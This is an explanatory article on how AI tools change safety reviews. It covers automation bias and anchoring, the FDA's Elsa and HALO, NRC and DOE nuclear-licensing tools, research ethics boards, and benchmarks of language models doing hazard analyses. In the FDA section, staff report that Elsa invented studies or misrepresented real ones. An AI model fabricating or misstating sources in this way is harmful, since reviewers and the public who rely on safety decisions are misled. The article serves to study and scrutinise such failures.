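# Human-AI teaming in safety review: how AI tools change what reviewers judge

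## What is a safety review, and what can an AI tool do in it?

A safety review is a formal examination of whether something is safe enough to proceed, carried out by people who did not make it. It may cover a drug, a nuclear reactor, a study on human volunteers, a factory machine or an AI model. The reviewers form a review body, which may be a board, a panel, an agency team or a single assessor, and they usually answer yes, no, or yes with conditions. In human-AI teaming, people and AI tools share this work. Many of the newer tools run on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from text and can summarise documents, answer questions about them and draft new ones.

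Safety reviewers work mostly from a file and rarely inspect what they are reviewing. The applicant, who wants approval, writes most of the file. An AI tool adds a second account, such as a summary of the file or a list of the hazards in it. AI output that contains a judgement about safety, such as a hazard list, a severity rating or a draft verdict, is a tool assessment. How much the assessment matters depends on which part of the review it replaces.

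### The steps of a review

Review bodies examine different things. A research ethics board reads the plan for a study on people before anyone is enrolled, and judges whether the risks to participants are reasonable and whether the consent form describes them honestly. A regulator's assessment team, such as the physicians, toxicologists and statisticians at a drug agency, examines the evidence a company submits and recommends whether to license the product. An engineering hazard team works through a design part by part, asks how each part could fail and what would happen if it did, and records which safeguards the design needs. In an AI developer's release review, staff look at the results of safety tests on a new model and decide whether the company will release it, to whom and with what protections.

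Their work nonetheless follows much the same seven steps. The body receives the file, checks that it is complete, sends it to the right specialists and decides how much scrutiny it needs. Someone then extracts facts such as doses, pressures, sample sizes and failure rates. Reviewers look for faults, which may be errors in the file or omissions from it. They rate how severe each fault is, often by combining the size of the possible harm with its likelihood. They then reach a decision. A named person or body signs off, and so takes responsibility for the decision. Afterwards, the reviewing body checks that the applicant has met its conditions and reads reports of accidents.

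Reviewers seldom go through the steps once, in order. A question to the applicant during the search for faults can lead to a revised file, and everyone may have to start again. But each step limits the ones after it. Reviewers can't find a hazard in a test report that the extraction step missed, and they can't rate the severity of a hazard they haven't found.

### Four functions that a tool can take over

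Engineers had to think about how to divide work between people and machines long before language models existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision, and acting on the decision. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so a system may gather all its data by machine and still leave the choice entirely to a person. The field describes these degrees on a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. Around the middle, it proposes one course of action and carries it out if a person approves. At the next level up, it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time, and at the top level it acts alone.

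Typical AI tools for safety review fit onto the four functions roughly as follows.

| Function | Steps of the review | Typical tools | What the person then judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Receiving and sorting the file, extracting facts | Search over the file, extraction of doses or test results into a table | The passages and the table |
| Analysing information | Sorting by risk, looking for faults, rating severity | Summaries, hazard lists, risk scores, severity ratings | The summary, list or score |
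| Choosing a decision | Deciding | A draft verdict, draft conditions for approval | The draft |
| Acting | Carrying out the decision, follow-up | Software that sends questions to the applicant or clears a case by itself | Nothing, unless someone checks afterwards |

The rows overlap in practice. Summarizing is partly judgment as well as clerical help, because leaving a paragraph out means treating it as unimportant. A hazard list with severity ratings is already halfway to a verdict. A tool's function also depends on what the review body does with its output, so it can change even when the software stays the same. A risk score is analysis as long as a person reads every case. If the review body then adopts a rule that low-scoring cases go through unread, the score determines the outcome of those cases, and the software may also carry out the decision.

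One reason to choose these functions with care is that automation, as Parasuraman and colleagues wrote, "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A reviewer who used to read a file and now checks a summary against it needs different skills and a different kind of attention. The new job may not be easier, because people who switch from doing a task to supervising a machine that does it often find that their mental workload goes up.

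### Teammate or tool?

That last observation comes from *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), which a National Academies committee of eleven researchers wrote for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The National Academies are private bodies that advise the United States on science, engineering and medicine. The report predates the current generation of language models, and its list of AI's weaknesses has dated more than its definitions.

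The committee takes its definition of a team from research on human crews. A team has two or more members with a common goal, roles of their own, and interdependence, meaning that what one member does depends on what the others do. A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that have to collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. An infantry soldier may rely heavily on a gun, a helmet or a map, but these are not team members, because they have no interdependent capabilities and share no understanding of the task. Several people who each report separately to an officer and get separate orders back are not a team either. Some human review panels would also fail to meet this definition, such as five experts who each send their comments to a chair and never confer. The committee counts an AI system as a team member only if it is capable of interdependence and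 has some autonomy in carrying out its part.

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has argued for decades that people should stay in control of their machines, objects to calling AI a "teammate". He fears that the word raises expectations designers cannot meet, leaving users "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers names such as "supertools" or "active appliances", which make it clear whose goals the machine serves. He also objects, as *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) records, that designers who set out to build a teammate tend to imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers can do and people cannot. Oren Etzioni, a professor emeritus at the University of Washington, said in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Make the Team* that calling an AI a partner anthropomorphises it. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, objects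 on moral grounds that talk of collaboration gives the machine credit that belongs to the people whose labour went into it.

The committee granted that Shneiderman's argument had merit, but replied that "team" describes what the members do and need not imply that they are alike. For example, armed forces have long worked with birds and other animals, and dogs and drones helped search a collapsed block of flats in Surfside, Florida, in 2021. The committee also held that being on a team does not give members equal authority or responsibility, and that the human should be in charge for ethical and practical reasons.

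Both camps therefore agree that people should be in command. They disagree about which word will lead designers to build better systems, which depends on how designers respond to the words, so neither side can settle it by definition. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to the computing pioneers J. C. R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 of a symbiosis between people and computers, and Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 wanted machines to augment the human intellect. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays, continues the debate.

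Whether an AI is called a "tool" or a "collaborator" also matters in a safety review because somebody has to sign off on the result. In interviews for *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), designers and developers were content to treat an LLM as a collaborator in brainstorming, where everything is provisional, but grew uneasy when it contributed to decisions. Once it feels like a collaborator, one of them said, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore". They were not safety reviewers, but the worry carries over easily to a body that exists to take responsibility for outcomes. "Tool" therefore seems the safer word, and it is also accurate for a summariser that runs when a reviewer asks it to.

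The word "tool" fits less well when an AI agent works through a file unprompted, writes to the applicant and passes its results on. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) rejects both "tool" and "teammate" for such agents. A person using a traditional tool starts the action, sets its limits and is responsible for all of it, but agents don't work that way. Calling them tools suggests that an organisation can leave its procedures unchanged.

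The committee thought that people and AI would do better together only if the people could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, control it in time, and make accurate decisions from its output. A review body that works from tool assessments depends most on its reviewers making accurate decisions from them.

### Kinds of error

Reviewers can make two kinds of error: a miss, which is a real fault that nobody reports, and a false alarm, which is a reported fault that isn't real. Reducing one tends to increase the other, since a reviewer who reports every faint suspicion will miss little but raise many false alarms. In a safety review, the applicant has a strong incentive to contest false alarms but none to point out misses.

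Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid puts forward, or to overlook what it leaves out, without enough checking. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in a definition that *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people let the aid stand in for their own looking. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on simulated flying and other tasks, separates two kinds of error that follow:

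- An omission error happens when a person fails to notice a problem because the aid failed to detect it. Participants in the experiment behind *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* made such errors when the software gave no alert about a faulty prescription.
- A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's advice without checking it against other information, or in spite of other information that contradicts it.

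A related term is automation complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it arises when people have several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention. An assessor with many files to review is in roughly that position.

Anchoring is the pull of a first answer on later judgement, and it can affect even diligent people. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), the final edition of the same report, describes people who start from the AI's recommendation and then gather information for or against it. The committee concludes that two independent checkers make a system more reliable, because a fault has to get past both, but that a person who starts from the AI's answer works in series with it, so an error in that answer makes the person more likely to err.

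### An invented case

Suppose a company submits a 600-page safety file for a new infusion pump, a hospital device that feeds a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. The file contains ten serious faults. One is that the alarm is too quiet for a busy ward, and another is that the company tested the battery only at room temperature. A competent reviewer who reads all 600 pages finds seven of the ten.

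Now the review body buys a tool that condenses the file to twelve pages. The summary covers eight of the ten faults, omitting the battery test fault and one other. A reviewer who reads only the summary can find at most eight, however able or attentive she is.

Whether she does better or worse than before depends first on how well she reads the summary. To equal her old result, she must catch seven of the eight faults in it, or 87.5 per cent, whereas she caught 70 per cent from the full file. She may well do so, because twelve pages are easier to read closely than 600. If she catches all eight, she beats her old score, but she still cannot find the two faults that the summary omits.

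The second is which two faults are missing. Suppose that, apart from those two, she recognises the same faults in the summary as she would have in the file. If the missing two are among the three she would have overlooked anyway, she still finds seven. If both are among her seven, she finds five. If the summary's gaps are unrelated to which faults she tends to overlook, she finds 5.6 on average, which is 80 per cent of seven. If she had read the whole file while the tool worked separately, together they would have missed only the faults that both overlooked, which is two at most.

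A reviewer can miss the battery test in more than one way, and the remedies differ. If she has the 600 pages but does not open them because the summary looks complete, she makes an omission error, which training or a change of habit might prevent. If the procedure gives her only the summary, she may miss the test without any bias or faulty reasoning, and more vigilance would not help.

The same twelve pages can also lead to the other errors. Suppose the tool confuses two units, and the summary lists an electrical leak that does not exist. The reviewer reports it to the company without looking up the test, which is a commission error. The company's engineers write back within days to correct it, whereas nobody writes in about the battery. Suppose the tool also rates the quiet alarm as "minor". She would have rated it "major" if she had worked from the file, but because she starts from "minor",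 she finds some reasons to raise it and stops at "moderate". This is anchoring, and it is hard to spot in her record, which shows that she disagreed with the tool and corrected it.

The reviewer could use the maker's 600-page file to judge whether the pump was safe, as far as the file showed. If she reads only the summary, she can judge whether it is clear and consistent and whether the eight faults it lists are serious. Even if she gets all of that right, she hasn't assessed the two faults it leaves out. She is then signing a decision about the pump after judging only the tool's account of it. A junior colleague's summary with the same two gaps would have put her in the same position. But the review body may run the tool on every file it receives, so if the tool tends to leave out battery tests, it may do so in many files.

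## Which parts of official reviews are AI tools doing now?

Some review bodies already use AI tools on real files. At the US agencies that license drugs and nuclear reactors, the tools mostly search documents, summarise them and write first drafts, and officials insist that people still make the decisions. The agencies have published many figures on speed and how many staff use the tools, but few on how often the output is wrong. A 2025 proposal for research ethics boards describes what a tool could do and calls for pilot studies to test whether it would work.

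### Drugs: the FDA and Elsa

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether drugs and many medical devices may go on sale in the United States. In June 2025, it launched Elsa, an internal LLM tool that all staff can use for reading, writing and summarising. The FDA said at the launch that Elsa could summarise reports of harm to patients, compare product labels, speed up the review of clinical trial plans and identify high-priority targets for inspection. Most of these tasks involve acquiring and analysing information. Identifying inspection targets is closer to making a decision, because it affects which factories are inspected.

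The best-known figure for time saved comes from Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner. *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) quotes his announcement that work which had taken one scientific reviewer two to three days now took six minutes. Makary was relaying one reviewer's remark and did not name the task. Assuming eight-hour working days, the tool would be 160 to 240 times faster. But six minutes is presumably the time Elsa needs to produce its output. If the reviewer then spends four hours checking that output against the documents, the whole job is only about four to six times faster, though that would still be a large gain. Skipping the check would preserve the full gain, but the reviewer would be relying on unverified text.

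Staff who spoke to Al-Faruque anonymously disagreed about Elsa. When two senior officials asked it who ran the agency, it named a former commissioner, and one of them attributed the outdated answers to data that ended in April 2024. A reviewer who uploaded test reports, asked Elsa questions about them, and had it compare them with international standards found only two minor mistakes when checking the answers. That is closer to a measurement than anything in Makary's announcement, but it is one user's check of documents that user chose. Other employees told the news site STAT that Elsa struggled with simple tasks and saved them little time, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality*.

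In July 2025, three employees made a more serious complaint, telling CNN that Elsa had made up studies or misrepresented real ones (reported in Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*). "Anything that you don't ..." one source said. Fluent but false output like this is usually called hallucination.

Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, had addressed the problem a month earlier at an industry meeting. He first said that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to cite them. He later narrowed the claim, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA* (2025), saying that Elsa can't hallucinate when staff use it on a document library with forced citations, but can without a library, like any other LLM. He made much the same concession after the CNN report, which The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*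 also covers. Walsh gave no error rate in either case.

His distinction is real, but citations protect against less than it implies. With a document library, the software finds passages that match the question and gives them to the model, which writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A reviewer can then catch an invented study quickly, because it has no source document. But the model may still misstate a real document, and a busy reviewer may not open the cited page to check. If the model leaves out an important result, the reviewer has no sentence or citation to check. Adam Rodman, of Harvard Medical School, told BioSpace that retrieval might lower the overall rate of hallucinations but make the remaining ones harder to spot.

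Walsh's second defence was that work at the FDA passes through several layers of people before anything leaves the agency. How well this protects against mistakes depends on what the people in each layer read. A team leader who checks the trial report may catch a mistake in the summary, but one who reads only the reviewer's memo, written from the summary, probably won't.

### From bringing data to Elsa to putting Elsa on the data

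In Elsa's first year, reviewers brought documents to it. That began to change in December 2025, when the FDA offered staff agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a task in several steps. The agency listed pre-market reviews and "review validation" among the uses, and said that using it was optional.

The larger change came on 6 May 2026 with Elsa 4.0 and a data platform, HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data). HALO combines more than 40 separate systems for applications and other submissions. The FDA began connecting it to Elsa so that staff no longer had to upload documents for each chat. Elsa 4.0 can also write documents, analyse figures, draw charts, turn scanned pages into searchable text and run custom agents. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," said Walsh, who expected it to become the main way into the FDA's systems soon.

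The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, thinks this matters more to drug companies than the new features do, because it could change how information surfaces during a review. A reviewer who uploads five test reports knows which five the answer comes from, and may remember a sixth, but if she puts her question to the whole platform, the software picks the documents. In the infusion pump case, the summary had gaps, but the reviewer knew which file it summarised. A search across 40 merged systems can also miss whole documents, and she can't identify them by checking the citations, which cover only what the search found.

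*US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant. She needs earlier submissions, the clearances of related devices, the results of the main clinical study and reports of injuries from devices already on sale. These used to sit in several systems, but HALO lets her query them together. It also makes old scans searchable, and a search can reveal things she would never have looked for. Athni warns that a retrieval error in one query can spread through the rest of the review, and that reviewers who rarely handle the primary evidence may lose the skill to judge it. The FDA's capacity to check the results is also uncertain, since its parent department dismissed about 3,500 of the agency's employees in April 2025 and later began to rehire some of them.

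Confidentiality limits what HALO may search. FDA staff may not use one company's application to inform their review of another's, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, the law firm Skadden's account of what officials said at a food and drug law conference in May 2026. One of those officials, Sridhar Mantha, said that HALO keeps data segmented by centre (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI*). Separating the drugs centre's data from the devices centre's does not by itself separate the files of two companies within the drugs centre.

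The officials told the conference that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, though they would not rule it out for the future. Steven Musser, who oversees food research at the agency, described a limit that also applies to drug review. The FDA uses AI to help assess from published papers whether a substance is toxic. The tool may show that 100 papers found the substance dangerous and three did not, but it does not assess which studies were well designed. A toxicologist has to do that, because three careful studies can outweigh a hundred poor ones. Musser's colleagues were more enthusiastic about using AI to gather material, a task they said had taken up about half of staff time. Skadden also notes that AI answers can vary between queries, so two reviewers who ask the same question may start from different accounts.

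Nearly all the figures officials have given measure use or speed. About 6,000 employees a week used Elsa in its first month. By April 2026 more than 80 per cent of staff were using generative AI, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials*, and early pilots had cut some administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a congressional committee that over 90 per cent of FDA reviewers were using AI tools to speed up drug approvals. None of these figures measures whether reviews that used Elsa caught more or fewer faults.

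Officials have accuracy figures for a related task, redacting confidential passages in records that the public has requested. At the conference they said AI-assisted redaction was 98 per cent accurate. In November 2026 the health department reported an error rate below 5 per cent in its own trials, according to MeriTalk's *HHS Launches Searchable Records Portal, Tests AI for FOIA Reviews*, and human analysts approve every redaction there. Redaction is easier to score than safety review because an analyst can usually tell from the page whether a passage should be hidden, while an expert has to know the whole file to tell whether a summary has left out a serious hazard. The FDA has an internal framework, REN Bench, for testing LLM output against its own data, but Skadden's description of it includes no scores.

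Athni reports that the FDA replaced Elsa's underlying model, Anthropic's Claude, with Google's Gemini between the tool's launch and version 4.0. The early reports therefore do not show how often Elsa 4.0 makes things up, whether they describe the invented studies of 2025 or the reviewer who found only two minor mistakes.

Makary, Walsh and Mantha, who promoted Elsa, had all left by late July 2026, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, though the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, called AI a top priority. In November the FDA announced two councils to oversee its use of "super intelligence", the term federal agencies had to use instead of "artificial intelligence" under a presidential order of September 2026. Staff may use the technology in an "assistive capacity" in reviews, inspections and investigations, according to National Law Review's *FDA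 Publishes Update on Use of “Super Intelligence” in Human Foods Program* (2026). That wording rules out a tool that approves a drug by itself, but leaves unclear whether a reviewer may work from Elsa's summary without opening the file.

### Nuclear reactors: the regulator's tools

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has moved more cautiously, at least in what it has published. Its *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, from September 2025, lists some ambitious uses for generative AI, including help with applications to raise a reactor's power output or renew its licence, reviews of advanced reactors that repeat an earlier design, environmental reviews, and preparation for inspections. But the plan doesn't distinguish the uses that staff were already introducing from those still under development.

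The agency's inventory of uses, in the NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, does separate them. In January 2026 it had four entries:

- SimplifAI, which retrieves and generates text for licensing, oversight and other regulatory work, was deployed.
- Microsoft's Copilot, for routine administration and communication, was deployed.
- USAi, which would give staff secure access to several language models, was still in development or acquisition.
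- Trials of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google's Gemini for Government, on non-sensitive information, were at the same early stage.

Only SimplifAI was both in use and meant specifically for regulatory work. The NRC expected it to make decisions more timely and preserve departing staff's knowledge, but the inventory gives no results. The inventory also omits research projects and sensitive uses, so staff may be using AI for more than it lists. The NRC states that AI does not substitute for professional judgement or legal interpretation.

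By November 2026 the NRC described larger ambitions, including stronger reviews of complex licence applications, but the accomplishments listed in its *Super Intelligence* (2026) are a steering committee, a public workshop held that September and the strategic plan. In the plan, the NRC promised performance indicators for each goal but had not yet set them.

### Nuclear reactors: a licensing chapter in a day

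Applicants for nuclear licenses also use AI to write their files. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had produced a 208-page licensing document in one day. The department said a team of people typically needs four to six weeks for the same task.

Gordian converted existing safety material into chapter 5 of a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licence application, rather than analysing a reactor's safety from scratch, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The Department of Energy (DOE) has its own process for authorising demonstration reactors, but a developer who later wants to build one commercially needs an NRC licence, which requires different documents. Gordian worked mainly from a preliminary safety analysis that experts had written for a generic gas-cooled reactor. It also had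 two related safety analyses, the NRC's public document database and the federal regulations. Experts had written "skill modules", instructions specifying what each section required, how the DOE's material corresponded to the NRC's rules and that every statement needed a citation. Gordian retrieved the relevant passages, wrote the text and flagged missing or inconsistent information.

An expert then assessed the draft for accuracy, gaps, consistency, grammar and structure. The department reported that the draft showed "quality, rigor, and depth". A spokesperson told Nuclear News that the expert's own verdict was more modest, and that the draft was "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first version for engineers to correct. That is useful if reaching the same point would otherwise take a month. But the one day covers only generating the text, not the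 expert's check or the work of writing the modules, and the department did not publish how many errors the expert found.

The spokesperson did name one weakness, which was that Gordian needed to get better at telling a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 700 to 750 degrees and must never exceed 850. If a draft gives 850 as the top of the operating range, it appears to allow the plant to run with no safety margin. Because 850 does appear in the cited source, someone who only checks figures against their sources would miss the error, but an engineer who knows what the figure is for would notice it.

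The department called the project, which used only openly available documents, a proof of concept. It plans a pilot with approved safety analyses from willing companies, a scoring scheme that would give Gordian's work a confidence grade, and a second AI agent to check documents against NRC guidance before submission. So when the department announced its success, it did not yet have the tools that could show how good the drafts are. It also cited a study by its own reactor innovation centre, which found that AI could cut both the time spent writing documents and the regulator's review time by up to half, but the one-day draft is relevant only to the writing time.

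### The case for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the federal government to keep generative AI out of nuclear permitting altogether. In *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*, the institute argues that operators must show they will control a plant's risks over its lifetime, and must take responsibility for those risks. Language models, it says, often produce false statements and tend to overgeneralise when they summarise scientific findings. Using AI in permitting therefore makes mistakes more likely, and even a minute error can compromise a safety threshold, with consequences as grave as widespread exposure to radiation.

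The confusion between limits and ranges is a concrete example of this argument. Some of the institute's evidence is less relevant. It cites work from 2024 and 2025 on the factual accuracy of general-purpose models, which have since improved. Answering short questions from memory is also a different task from answering with citations to documents the tool is given. The research on overgeneralised summaries is more relevant to a tool that restates safety analyses.

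Teams of engineers also make mistakes in 208-page drafts, and neither the institute nor the department gives error counts for comparable human and AI drafts. A ban makes sense if AI drafts contain more dangerous errors than human ones, or errors that experts are worse at spotting. If experts catch AI errors as reliably as they catch a colleague's, the institute's argument is much weaker. The department assumes that they do. Its motto for the project is that experts design, AI accelerates and experts validate, but one expert's reading of one chapter is weak evidence that experts can validate AI drafts reliably.

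### What the regulator reads when applicants use AI

AI could change the NRC's work even if the NRC used no AI tools itself. The department intends to have AI write drafts and experts refine and review them. An engineer who is given a finished chapter on a cooling system has to notice what is wrong with it without having had to work out, as its writer would, which temperature is a limit and why. The file that reaches the NRC may therefore contain passages that nobody on the applicant's side has thought through from the beginning.

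The regulator may also lose some clues. A muddled section or a missing table can suggest weak analysis, and reviewers learn to ask questions there, but an AI tool can write equally clearly about strong and weak analyses. However, Gordian flagged gaps in its sources, and the department's spokesperson argued that such gaps might otherwise persist through several rounds of human review. The NRC gets a better file than before if applicants pass these flags on or fill the gaps with proper analysis. If applicants only have the tool make the gaps less noticeable, the file looks better but is worse than before.

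Lawyers are giving drug companies similar advice. Skadden suggests running submissions through AI before filing, and Hogan Lovells suggests checking how "AI-ready" the key parts are, with consistent terms and conclusions clearly tied to the data. Much of this would help human readers too. But one AI tool may then prepare a file that another summarises for the reviewer, and if both run on similar models, the second may miss the same faults as the first.

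### Research ethics boards

Research ethics boards, which American universities and hospitals call institutional review boards (IRBs), are often slow, and their decisions can be inconsistent. *Chat-IRB?* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2025) proposes language models built specifically for these boards. Developers would fine-tune a model, which means training it further, on the literature on ethics review and an institution's own data. The model could also look up current information relevant to the study under review.

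Under the proposal, such a model would screen applications before the board sees them, carry out a preliminary analysis, check for consistency and support the decision. The last of these tasks comes close to drafting a verdict. In a sleeping pill trial, screening might show that the researchers forgot to attach the consent form, and the preliminary analysis might show that the form doesn't warn volunteers against driving the next morning. A consistency check could compare the study with earlier ones and show that the board had demanded such a warning twice before.

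Consistency with past decisions is valuable when those decisions were sound. Suppose a board has for years accepted payments to volunteers that were high enough to tempt poor people into risky trials. A model trained on the board's records would treat such payments as normal and flag a stricter decision as inconsistent. Members would need to know whether the flagged decision was a mistake or a correction of past mistakes.

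Another objection would remain even if the tools became more accurate. On this view, approving a study on people means considering what it asks of the volunteers, judging that it is fair to ask it, and being able to defend that judgement to the volunteers and to other board members. Predicting the board's vote, even perfectly, involves none of this. Someone who holds this view can accept software that finds missing forms, but will object if members adopt a moral conclusion they did not reach themselves.

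Porsdam Mann et al. want to keep human judgement in critical decisions, and they list over-reliance on AI among the remaining problems. Their principle helps with many cases, since checking for a missing signature takes no deliberation, but it is hard to say which decisions are critical. Many boards send low-risk studies to a single member instead of the full panel, so judging a study low-risk determines how many people will consider it. A tool could easily take over that judgement because it looks like clerical screening. If the sleeping-pill trial is classified as low-risk by mistake, most of the board will never discuss whether the volunteers should drive home.

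## How good are the safety assessments that AI tools produce?

The invented studies that FDA staff complained about show that an AI tool can misreport a safety file, but not how often. Researchers have tried to measure this by giving language models a safety task to do alone, then comparing the output with an expert's analysis of the same case or asking experts to judge it. Most of this work is on hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong with a design. The models write long lists that mix useful entries with wrong ones, and they name hazards better than they rate them. The number of real hazards they miss is much harder to measure, because nobody has a complete list.

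### Hazards in a chemical plant

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of engineers examines a system such as a chemical plant one section at a time. They apply guide words like "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure. For each deviation this produces, such as "more pressure", they record its possible causes, its consequences and the existing safeguards on a worksheet.

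Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave the same piping diagram to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini, and had each one fill in a whole HAZOP worksheet by itself. All four models scored above 86 per cent for similarity to a worksheet prepared by experts, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios they wrote were valid.

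The two results are compatible because a worksheet can resemble a good one and still contain engineering errors. Suppose the experts wrote that a tank's inlet valve sticks open and the tank overflows. If a model writes that the valve sticks closed and the tank overflows, its answer matches theirs in nearly every word, but a closed inlet valve can't cause an overflow.

Gemini wrote the most, with an average of 34.3 scenarios per worksheet. If its share of valid scenarios lay within the range for the four models, roughly 7 to 13 of them made sense, and an engineer would have had to find and remove more than 20. The share of valid scenarios measures false alarms. It doesn't measure what share of the plant's real hazards the models found, and a model could improve its percentage by listing only the five most obvious ones. The safeguards also relied too heavily on procedures, which in a plant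 might mean more training or more frequent inspections. A relief valve would protect people even if somebody forgot the procedure.

*Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a system that writes about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. The cheapest worksheet, from Llama, cost about one cent. Liang and Sin want engineers to spend the time they save on critical review. As with Elsa's six-minute task, checking the output may take far longer than writing it. At three minutes a row, it would take about ten hours. Whether that is better than writing the worksheet by hand depends on how many rows are wrong. Liang and Sin could not test this against industrial worksheets because too few are available.

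### Naming a hazard and rating it

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?*, Collier, Gruss and Abrahams separated two skills: listing the ways a product could fail and scoring each failure. In November 2023 they asked ChatGPT 3.5 to do both for six kinds of consumer product with a history of recalls, including fire extinguishers, hammers and window blinds. The model scored each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. Engineers call this a failure mode and effects analysis, and they multiply the three scores to decide which failures to deal with first. Thirteen product safety professionals then rated the output in 24 assessments covering five of the products.

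The experts rated the lists of failures good or better for completeness in 79 per cent of the assessments and for accuracy in 71 per cent. They thought less of the scores, rating them only poor or fair 54 per cent of the time for severity, about 70 per cent for likelihood and 65 per cent for detection. "It is not clear what data informs the numbers," one expert wrote. Another thought that the model had put all the hazards at the high end for likelihood and for difficulty of detection. Engineers multiply the three scores to rank the failures, so a failure with a severity of 8 comes to 72 if the other two scores are 3, and to 512 if they are 8. If nearly every failure scores high, the design team can't use the ranking to decide where to start.

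The good marks for completeness may also overstate how complete the lists are, since the experts may have overlooked the same things as the model. One expert noticed that the list for fire extinguishers left out the pressure vessel, one of the most dangerous parts of the product. It holds the contents under pressure and is critical enough to need regular outside inspection.

ChatGPT proposed rather better safeguards than the models in the chemical plant study. Product safety engineers prefer to remove a hazard, then to guard against it, and only then to warn people about it. Collier and colleagues classed 63 of ChatGPT's 114 proposed measures as removing the hazard, 17 as guarding against it and 34 as warnings or training. But some of the measures were impractical, such as building eye protection into a hammer.

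Results also depend on the type of hazard. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI in safety engineering, cites Dokas's benchmark *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026) as showing significant variation between categories. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), five models assessed sensor data from 60 scenarios. They were almost perfect at detecting when a single reading had passed its safety limit, but none gave a precautionary warning in the tested scenarios where several readings had risen together and each was still below its limit.

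In a storage room, gas concentration, temperature and pressure might all stand at 90 per cent of their limits. Each reading passes on its own, but together they may mean that a leak has started. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* found that models did well at comparing single readings with limits, which a simple alarm can do, but were weak at spotting combined risks like this one. A reviewer who only checks limits adds little to the alarm, even if one could defend the models' silence on the grounds that no reading broke a limit. The weakness was very stable across 1,800 answers, with each scenario in two formats and three runs per model, so asking again would not have helped.

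### Unsafe commands

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers, human or machine, that give commands to whatever they control. For each command, engineers ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong moment, or to stop it too soon or too late.

An STPA of a car's automatic emergency brake would include braking too late for a pedestrian and braking hard on a clear motorway with a lorry close behind. In the second case every part may be working as designed, which is why engineers use STPA alongside methods that look for broken components.

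The early results were mixed. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023), Diemert and Weber had an analyst use ChatGPT to look for causes of hazards in three increasingly complex versions of a simple system, and concluded that such models might be useful to human analysts. Siddique reports that 64 per cent of the responses contained useful information. In 2024, Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

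Later work reached roughly the same view. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, applied ChatGPT to an emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand. They varied the prompts, the complexity of the input and the way people worked with the model. They concluded that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without human intervention, but that a carefully designed collaboration could outperform human experts. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, tested ChatGPT and Gemini, each without human help, on STPA and a related method. Both models had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and followed the instructions more closely.

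*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool that prevents one kind of miss, in which the AI model skips a command it has already identified. After the model lists the controllers and their commands, ordinary software creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. It can still leave a command off the initial list or fill an entry with nonsense.

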